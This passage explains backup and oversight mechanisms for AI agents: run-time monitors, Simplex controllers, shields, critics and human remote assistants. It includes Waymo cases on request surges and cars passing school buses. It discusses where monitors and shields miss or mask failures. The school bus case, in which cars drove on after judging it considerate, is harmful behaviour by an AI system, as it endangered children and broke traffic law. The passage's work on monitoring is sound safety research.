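A handover policy can beat both the agent and the human on average, but it can never beat the better of the two in any single case. Suppose the agent has a loss of 4 near ambulances and none near trucks, the human has the reverse, and both situations are equally common. Each has an average loss of 2, and a perfect handover has a loss of 0, but in each situation the team only matches whichever of them was already right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that this limit applies to every rule that selects one of the team members' answers.

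Averaging two numerical predictions can give a more accurate answer than either one alone. If the true distance is 10 meters and the two estimates are 8 and 12, their average is exactly right. But averaging actions can be dangerous. If one driver would steer left around an obstacle and the other would steer right, the average would send the car into the obstacle.

The human and the agent could also exchange information before deciding. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) study two parties who see different features and take turns stating and revising their predictions, without sharing the features. This could be useful if a person notices something that the agent's sensors can't record. Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the final predictions are about as accurate as those of the best model in a given class that sees all the features.

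The main condition is that whenever the combined features help predict the outcome, one party's features alone must help at least a little. This fails, for example, when a driver has to stop if exactly one of two warning lights is on, and each party sees only one light. If each light is on half the time, independently of the other, both parties always predict a 50% chance of having to stop. They agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, although together they have all the information they need.

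Developers can also train a model from the start to work in a team with a person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to focus on cases that people find difficult and to ask for human input on cases that are difficult for the model. In scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, the resulting teams did better than the people or the models alone. According to Synced (2020), an AI news site, this training helped most when the model had limited capacity or when some errors were more costly than others. The tasks were classification problems, in which the decision on one case does not affect the next.

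In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested real people on a task in which each decision did affect the next. In their wildfire game, 1,600 participants chose which burning tile on a map to deal with next. An AI agent scored the available actions, and the system let the player choose only from the highest-scoring ones. Players with this support scored about 30% higher than players without it, and just over 2% higher than the AI agent alone.

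The system rescales the agent's scores so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then adds a small random boost to every score except the best, and offers the player every action whose score is within ε of the best. Ignoring the boost, if four actions score 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0, the player can choose between the first two when ε is 0.1 and among all four when ε is 1. The system finds a good value of ε by trying several, discarding the ranges that lead to low rewards and searching the remaining ranges more finely.

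This uses the player's judgment without anyone having to decide who should be in control. But a small ε can also prevent the player from correcting a blind spot. If the agent doesn't recognize an ambulance and gives pulling over the lowest score, the system will remove the one action the player needs.

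## A second automatic system as the backup

A person needs time to take over and can't watch every run, so developers often use a second program as the helper. There are three common designs:

| Design | When the backup acts | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | The system is about to leave the region in which a simple controller can keep it safe | A controller with a safety proof and a model of the physics |
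| Shield | The policy chooses an action that could lead to a forbidden state | A formal safety rule and a model of what each action can do |
| Stronger policy on call | A failure predictor raises an alarm | A better policy that can continue a run midway, and a useful predictor |

### A simple controller near the edge of safety

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor overrides the main controller only when safety requires it. Here the main controller was the pilot, but it can also be a learned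 policy.

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor overrides the main controller by switching to a backup controller. The monitor has to distinguish states that merely break no rule now from states in which the backup can still prevent a later violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

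Suppose the backup can brake with a deceleration of a. A car at distance x from the wall, moving toward it at speed v, can stop in time if v² ≤ 2ax. The monitor therefore computes

h = 2ax − v²

and switches to the backup when h falls to a small positive margin ε. With a deceleration of 8 m/s² and 25 meters to the wall, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, or 72 km/h.

The margin is necessary because the monitor checks the state only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common method of shrinking the safe region by the farthest the state can move in one time step. At 20 m/s with a check every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 meters between checks, so the monitor should treat the wall as at least 2 meters closer than it is.

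This switching condition does not depend on the policy's confidence, so the backup takes over at the same point whether the policy has high or low confidence in accelerating toward the wall. The design can therefore stop confident errors that most warning signals miss, if the monitor's model includes the danger.

Engineers may be unable to write the safe region of a complex system as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state and check that it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an airplane. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks while the system runs can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case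 studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### A measured example with reinforcement learning

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, combined a simple backup with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policies stabilized simulated systems such as a pole on a cart, and also chose how long to wait before the next control update. Before each action, the monitor predicted a safety-critical quantity, such as the tilt of the pole, at the time of the next update:

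predicted tilt = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

Here q is the current tilt, q̇ is its rate of change, q̈ is the acceleration expected under the chosen action, and τ is the waiting time. If the predicted tilt was beyond a threshold in either direction, the backup replaced the action and shortened the wait to the minimum.

For example, suppose the threshold is 8° and the pole is tilted 4°, with the tilt growing at 10° per second and accelerating at 20° per second squared. With a wait of 0.3 seconds, the predicted tilt is 4 + 3 + 0.9 = 7.9°, and the policy keeps control. With a wait of 0.4 seconds, the predicted tilt is 9.6°, and the backup takes over.

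Haroon and colleagues set the threshold below the tilt at which the backup would need more force than it had. In the cart-and-pole task, the best policy triggered the backup 0.04% of the time. For comparison, they trained policies without a backup, using an adjustable penalty for violating the same limit. These policies had hard safety violations at rates of up to 35%.

The takeover rate was low partly because each takeover reduced the policy's reward during training, which taught it to stay away from the threshold. But a low rate is not evidence that the backup works. Haroon and colleagues also tested a more detailed drone model, for which their safety proof did not hold. The policy flew it well without triggering the backup, so the test did not show whether the backup could have rescued it.

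### Interrupting too often and returning control

A backup can also intervene too early. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers studied when pilots themselves would pull up and found that a maneuver was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

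A backup controller can take over from a learned policy earlier than necessary because engineers can often prove safety for only part of the region that is actually safe. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by computing safe regions for several backup controllers in advance and combining them during the run according to the conditions. They tested the method on a physical robot that followed a path under a policy trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

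The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever after a takeover, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Their version returns control to the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the warning condition ends, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for instance, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly near the boundary, like an agent with a single risk threshold.

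*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasizes that the backup doesn't need to do the main controller's job. For example, a delivery robot's backup may only be able to brake. Such a limited backup is easier to prove safe, but a takeover can prevent a crash without completing the delivery.

### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so developers can add it to an already trained policy.

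To build a shield, engineers write the safety rule in a formal language and make a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always responds in the worst way the model permits. The winning region W contains every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In state s, the shield permits

{a : every possible next state after action a is in W}

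and blocks all other actions.

In one example, a water tank must stay above 0 liters and below 100. Water flows in at up to 2 liters per second when the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening it can therefore add 6 liters before the agent can close it. From 93 liters, the level could reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 liters.

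Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car with deep Q-learning to drive around a block. Without a shield, the car still crashed into walls at the end of training. With a shield that took two seconds to compute, it learned faster and never crashed.

A shield can hide a policy's blind spots without removing them. If the agent chooses an unsafe action and receives the reward for the shield's safe replacement, training does not discourage the unsafe choice. Penalizing the agent instead does discourage it, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

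The guarantee also depends on the model being correct. If the inflow could reach 4 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could raise the level to 105. When an observation contradicts the model, this construction counts it as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on instead of becoming more cautious.

A shield against collisions could miss the ambulance error, just as a search that counts only collisions could. To prevent that error, the shield would also need a rule about pulling over and a sensor that detects ambulances.

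### Shields without an exact model

Much recent work tries to relax the need for a known model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) introduce a shield that needs only a set of possible values for each transition probability, which developers can estimate from samples. The paper proves that the shield permits exactly those policies that are safe for the whole set. The proof does not apply if the true probabilities lie outside the set.

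*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent collects data. Safety and exploration then conflict, because the agent cannot learn whether an action is safe if the shield never permits it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a shield with the Simplex idea. The method learns a model of how the system moves, tracks the model's uncertainty, and switches to a simple backup controller when the system might not recover within a fixed number of steps.

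Shields remain uncommon in practice, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026) blame mainly on a lack of tools that connect shields to standard training software. Their paper, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provides such a tool. The difficulty is more basic for long robot manipulation tasks that involve physical contact, for which a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, found weak formal support. It is hard to write a proven backup controller for folding a shirt, so a developer may have to use another learned policy, which has no proof.

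### When takeovers do more good than harm

Without a proof, developers have to measure whether takeovers help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare runs of the same tasks with and without interventions. A recovery is a task that fails without interventions and succeeds with them, and a disruption is the reverse. If p is the failure rate without interventions, r is the share of failures that become successes, and d is the share of successes that become failures, then

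change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions help if p is above the break-even failure rate, d / (r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues tested this on language-model agents. At each step, a small language model, the critic, estimated the probability that the agent would fail. If that probability was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or added a warning to its instructions. The same agent then continued, so these experiments did not test a handover to a different controller.

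In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions recovered 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%, so the interventions should help. Per 1,000 tasks, the calculation is as follows:

| Result without interventions | Tasks | Share that changes | Effect on successes |
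|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 890 | 12% | +107 |
| Success | 110 | 56% | −62 |
| Total | 1,000 | | +45 |

This is a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The pilot predicted the direction correctly but not the size. On the full set of 202 tasks, the success rate rose from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on the type of intervention. With the pilot's recovery and disruption rates, the formula would have predicted a gain of about 8 points. The difference is probably because the estimate of the disruption rate was very uncertain, since an agent with an 11% success rate succeeds on only about five of 50 tasks.

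The result was very different on HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from several documents. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out runs, pooled over three agents. Yet rollbacks cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, by 26 points, from 64% to 38%. The interventions must therefore have disrupted at least 41% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The critic's AUROC for this agent alone was still 0.90. Rollbacks did not change the success rate of another agent, GLM-4.7.

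Most of the harm came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one example, an agent immediately identified the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. After the critic intervened, the agent started searching, and the critic kept intervening until the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

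Better predictions would have helped only a little. If the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise have failed, it would have gained 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. That option suits tasks such as answering questions, where a failed attempt can be discarded, but not robot tasks where a mistake, such as breaking a plate, can't be undone.

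Some recoveries and disruptions would happen without the intervention. Suppose an agent succeeds by chance in half of its attempts at every task. Running all the tasks a second time would "recover" 50% of the failures and "disrupt" 50% of the successes, for a net change of zero. A high recovery rate is therefore not enough to show that a backup works. Developers need to compare the net change with the net change from interventions at random times.

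### Calling a stronger policy

Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, included such comparisons in a test of robot policies. The weak policy was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with 450 million parameters, and the backup was π0.5, which has 4.14 billion. AEGIS decides when the larger model should take over:

1. **Probe.** Like the *SAFE* probe, a small network predicts failure from the weak policy's activations. It learned from the first 30% of each training run and had an AUROC of 0.76 on that part of new runs.
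2. **Gate.** A conformal threshold turns the score into an alarm. The gate ignores alarms in the first 20% of a run, to avoid the kind of early disruption that Vasudev and colleagues found, and limits the number of handovers.
3. **Handover.** The stronger policy takes over after the weak one has finished its current group of ten actions. It keeps control for at least three groups, and the weak policy returns only after the risk score has stayed below a lower threshold.

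Chen compared AEGIS with two controls. The first used the stronger policy for the same number of steps, at similar points in the run, but chose the steps without the probe. The second triggered handovers at random moments, at the same rate as AEGIS. All versions started from the same 700 combinations of task and initial conditions in LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks. The weak policy failed in 646 of these.

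| Version | Failures recovered (of 646) | Successes disrupted (of 54) | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy alone | 0 | 0 | 7.7% |
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Same budget, no probe | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random timing | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |
| Stronger policy throughout | about 206 (31.9%) | about 8 | 36.0% |

AEGIS recovered about twice as many failures as either control, so the probe helped choose when to switch. The size of the advantage is less certain because the simulator sometimes gave different results when a run was repeated on another machine. When Chen redrew the results at random from the available repeats, AEGIS always stayed ahead, but its typical lead fell from 5.4 to 2.5 points over the first control and from 5.0 to 2.7 points over the second.

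The stronger policy was in control for 38% of the steps. Judging by parameter counts, AEGIS needs about half as much computing power as running the stronger policy all the time, rather than 38%, because the weak policy has to keep running to supply the probe. But running the stronger policy throughout recovered three times as many failures, so a developer with enough computing power to do that would do better to use the stronger policy alone.

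The weak policy's very low success rate also makes AEGIS look more useful than it might be elsewhere. With a recovery rate of 10.1% and a disruption rate of 18.5% (10/54), AEGIS raises the success rate only if the policy fails in more than about 65% of its runs. If the weak policy had failed in half of its runs and these two rates had stayed the same, AEGIS would have lowered the success rate by about 4 points. The rates would probably change with a better policy, and 54 successes are too few to measure disruption precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the disruption rate is about 10% to 31%, which puts the break-even failure rate between roughly 50% and 75%.

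In a pilot, the success rates were about 33% for the weak policy and 95% for the strong one, far above the 7.7% and 36% in the main test. A method that returned to an earlier point in the run and tried again recovered 15.5% of the failures, more than AEGIS. This comparison is hard to interpret because Chen describes the method in one place as using only the weak policy and in another as running a strong one. If it used only the weak policy, going back was more effective than switching to the strong policy.

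### Failures that both systems share

As with a human helper, a backup is useful only if it succeeds where the main policy fails. In Chen's test, the stronger policy failed in about 68% of the runs where the weak policy failed and in about 15% of the runs where it succeeded. This is a correlation of about 0.3 by the formula for overlapping failures given earlier. The overlap doesn't prove that the two policies made the same mistakes, because some runs may have been difficult for any policy. But the overlap does limit what AEGIS could achieve, because its probe predicts whether the weak policy will fail, not whether the stronger one would succeed.

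A backup's average success rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose the main policy fails in 10% of situations, and developers can choose between two backups. The alarm in the last row goes off in 80% of the situations where the main policy fails and in 10% of those where it succeeds.

| | Backup A | Backup B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on its own | 5% | 15% |
| Failure rate where the main policy fails | 40% | 5% |
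| Combined failure rate with a perfect alarm | 4% | 0.5% |
| Combined failure rate with the imperfect alarm | 5.3% | 3.9% |

B is the better backup, although on its own it fails three times as often as A. With the imperfect alarm, using A as the backup is slightly worse than using A alone.

Two policies trained on the same data are likely to fail in the same situations, just as the models in an ensemble can share an error. Using a larger model or starting training from a different random point would not supply the experience missing from that data. Even training the backup separately may not be enough if the methods are similar. The ring attack on KataGo suggests this, because it also worked against other Go programs.

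Chen also tested a backup from a different model family, GR00T N1.7, and recovered 15.5% of the failures. This might mean its failures overlapped less with those of the weak policy, but GR00T may just be the stronger backup. Telling these explanations apart would require running GR00T alone on the same tasks.

A simple physics-based controller doesn't learn from the policy's training data, so it can't inherit the gaps in that data. But it can share the policy's sensors. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it depends on and does not start a maneuver if one of them has failed. This protects against faults the monitor can detect, but not against a working camera that can't distinguish an ambulance from a white van.

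Developers can use a simulator to measure how often the backup fails in the same situations as the main policy. They can collect situations where the main policy fails, start the backup a few seconds before each failure, and count how often it succeeds. Repeating this from earlier and later starting points would show how much warning the backup needs. The test covers only failures the developers have already found, so it can't rule out a shared blind spot in situations the simulator doesn't contain.

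## People as the backup in practice

People take time to respond, lose concentration and can handle only so many requests, but the switching and deferral methods described so far mostly assume a helper who is always attentive, free and able to act at once. How much this matters depends on the person's job. A supervisor, such as the driver of a partly automated car, watches the system continuously and steps in when something looks wrong. Supervisors can catch errors that the system doesn't detect, but they have to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens. A remote assistant doesn't have to keep watch, because the system sends a request when it needs help, but the assistant can't help with a problem that the system never reports.

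### How long a takeover takes

In the switching algorithms, a new driver's action takes effect at the next step, but a person needs time to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from an automated car. The average response took about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 80 meters. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or another device.

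Some people take over much more slowly than average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at 70 miles per hour when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when people also had a second task. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, enough for the car to travel about 800 meters.

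A driver who has taken back control may still drive badly. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds of warning before an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control.

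These delays reduce the value of a failure predictor. Suppose a driver needs seven seconds to respond, and a monitor catches 90% of failures but gives at least seven seconds' warning for only half of those. The driver then gets useful warning of only 45% of failures. A remote assistant can avoid this problem if the car can first stop safely and wait for an answer.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

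*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested drivers supervising an automated car on a real track. The car steered and braked reliably for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object although they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. They apparently still expected the car to avoid the object.

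People also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

That experiment involved no automation, but the same effect would make a person a worse supervisor as the policy gets better. Suppose a supervisor's miss rates are the same as in the experiment. If a policy improves from failing in 10% of situations to failing in 1%, the share of situations with an unnoticed failure falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. This is only about a fivefold drop, although the policy itself fails a tenth as often.

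The supervisor may have even less information when the policy has a blind spot. A car that drives confidently past an ambulance gives no sign of trouble, so the supervisor has to notice both the ambulance and the car's failure to recognize it. If the supervisor misses the error, an incorrect "acceptable" label would go into the map of blind spots.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

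The meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), compared human-AI teams with either the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better. It measured the difference in performance in units of standard deviation, so that results from different tasks were comparable.

| Comparison | Average difference between the team and its better member |
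|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The person was better than the AI system | +0.46 |
| The AI system was better than the person | −0.54 |

Teams of people and AI systems usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. They fell short on decision tasks and did better at creating content. One likely reason for the losses is that people could not tell when the AI system was right, so they overruled good answers and accepted bad ones. In most of these experiments, the person saw the system's advice and made the final decision, so the results apply most directly to a person who can overrule a policy at any time. Handing over control only where the person is known to be stronger could work better. Some later teams did outperform both members, including those in the wildfire game described earlier, which did so narrowly.

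### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose one operator supports 40 vehicles, and each vehicle asks for help once an hour for one minute. The operator is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, or two thirds of the time. Some requests still have to wait because they arrive at random and sometimes overlap. If every request takes the same time s, and the operator is busy for a share ρ of the time, queueing theory gives

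average wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

With requests of one minute, this gives the following waits:

| Vehicles per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 15 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |

Going from 40 to 54 vehicles raises the workload by about a third but makes the average wait more than four times as long.

If one event makes all 40 vehicles request help within five minutes, the operator receives 40 minutes of work. The last vehicle waits about 34 minutes, and the average wait is about 17 minutes, even though the operator was idle for a third of the time before the event.

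A larger team shortens waits when requests overlap by chance, but not when one event affects every vehicle. With ten operators and 400 vehicles, the average wait in normal use falls from a minute to about two seconds, because an operator is nearly always free. If all 400 vehicles request help within five minutes, the last one still waits about 34 minutes. To keep up with such an event, the company would need eight operators for every 40 vehicles, and each would be busy only 8% of the time on ordinary days.

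Blind spots can easily cause surges in requests for help, because vehicles that run the same software tend to have difficulty with the same situations. A company that staffs for an average day would therefore have too few operators when many vehicles need help at once.

### Deferring to experts who are busy

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, included the queue in the decision to ask for help. In their model, a language model answers a series of questions and can pass each one to a group of experts. The cost of each round is

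c_hold × B + c_exp × (1 if deferred) + c_e × (1 if not deferred and wrong)

B is the number of questions already waiting, c_hold is the cost of keeping one waiting for a round, c_exp is the cost of a review, and c_e is the cost of a wrong answer. If h is the probability that the language model is right, the best policy defers when

c_e × (1 − h) > M(B)

M(B) is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay to later questions. It replaces the fixed cost of asking in the simple handover rule.

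Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer, 5 for a review and 1 for each round of waiting. An expert has a 50% chance of finishing a question in each round. For the last question of the day, the model gives M(B) = 6 + 2B, where B is the number of questions already waiting. The system should therefore ask the expert when the risk of error is above 6% if no questions are waiting, 16% if five are waiting and 46% if 20 are. Earlier in the day, the thresholds would usually be higher, because an extra question can also delay later ones.

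The value of h is unknown at first. The system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers the question, and only after the expert has worked through the queue. As with the paid forecasts described earlier, a system that stops deferring too soon can't correct its estimate. The algorithm therefore uses a low estimate of h until it has enough evidence, which makes it defer more often at the beginning.

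Saketos and colleagues tested this on mathematical and medical questions. On one set of medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts always finished before the next question arrived. When the experts fell behind, it greatly reduced the extra cost compared with ignoring the queue.

The model assumes that experts are always right and that each question's difficulty is independent of the others. The second assumption excludes events that make every vehicle ask for help at the same time. A longer queue also reduces safety, because the thresholds then leave more of the doubtful decisions to the system.

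### Helpers who tire

The helper's error rate also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Even in simple image labeling, Mou and colleagues found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

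A fixed estimate of the helper's skill can lead to the wrong handovers when that skill varies. If an agent fails 10% of the time, and a helper fails 5% of the time when rested and 15% when tired, the helper's average of 10% makes the two look equally reliable. The agent should keep control when the helper is tired and hand over when the helper is rested, if the lower failure rate justifies asking.

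Mou and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when to defer to an expert, using the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers as an extra input. The table shows the whole system's accuracy on image labeling. The experts were simulated to follow the accuracy curves of three real people.

| Expert | Deferral rule that ignores time | Rule that uses the expert's record |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
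| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

The system also did better than the classifier or the expert alone. When the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the gain came from learning, during training, how the expert's performance usually declines. Withholding the expert's recent record during the test lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The record mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. On chest X-rays, with an expert whose simulated fatigue the researchers had deliberately exaggerated, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

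A system that stops deferring to a tired expert can't detect when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest asking the expert occasionally to check. Taking cases away from a tired expert also reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the system has a blind spot in those cases.

Robotaxi companies mainly manage fatigue through schedules. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, May Mobility described a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, plus a 30-minute lunch.

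### How robotaxis ask for help

Robotaxi services are the largest everyday test of using people as a backup. Developers train the driving systems only partly by reinforcement learning, so these services are better evidence about the human backup than about the training method.

Waymo's remote assistants give advice and do not drive. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, close to the ratio in the worked example. Agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and return to a shared pool after each request.

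The car stays in control while it waits and can reject the answer. Waymo's letter to Markey gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. An answer usually arrives within seconds, but in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before the agent responds. Waymo's cars also request help in some situations where they could confidently proceed. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how often the cars would fail without help.

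This is closer to requesting information than to handing over control. It avoids the takeover delay, since nobody has to start driving a moving car. Other companies give people slightly more control. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour, and only after the car has slowed to 2 miles per hour or less.

Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none would disclose how often its operators intervene. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, after it had improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles.

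### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked well in smaller outages.

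According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

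The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 vehicles operated in the affected area, an average of more than eight crossings per vehicle. A car that had just received an answer could soon send the same request again, so the surge of requests lasted longer than the single burst in the worked example.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in that period. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as those related to dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, because only 829 vehicles were in the area.

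According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times, and at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge also slowed the hotline that first responders use to reach the company. In its own filing, San Francisco reported long waits for the city's 911 dispatchers.

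Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each request was reasonable on its own, but the system treated hundreds of cars with the same question as separate cases, and waiting did more harm as more cars stood still. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. A human agent who helps one car at a time may not be able to clear such a jam, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

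Waymo has since made two changes that address the shared cause. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole region as having a blackout. The cars in that region then need fewer confirmations, so one decision replaces many identical requests. But agents also check fewer crossings, which is safe only if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo believes.

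### Passing stopped school buses

In the power cut, the cars detected their own uncertainty, but the human backup could not keep up. Adding more human agents makes no difference when a car makes a serious error without any sign of uncertainty, as Waymo's cars did around school buses in the fall of 2025.

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars could drive on after stopping for one. A feature made the cars avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software could then classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on.

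The car had recognized the bus and had often stopped for it correctly. The error came later in its reasoning, when it concluded that driving on was the considerate thing to do. A confidence threshold would probably not have helped, since nothing in this reasoning depended on doubt. The error was a blind spot caused by a conflict between two goals rather than by a missing feature.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, from September 22. Waymo identified the cause in October, after noticing an increase in such events, and updated all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. There were no collisions, but Waymo linked 12 citations to the error. Outside observers also played a large part in finding cases. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a message from the regulator to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had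 documented by November 24. Many school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, so they in effect acted as a second monitor.

NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after an earlier report. The agency reasoned that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so other incidents of this kind had probably already happened. This inference makes sense for a systematic error, because every car with the same software is likely to repeat it.

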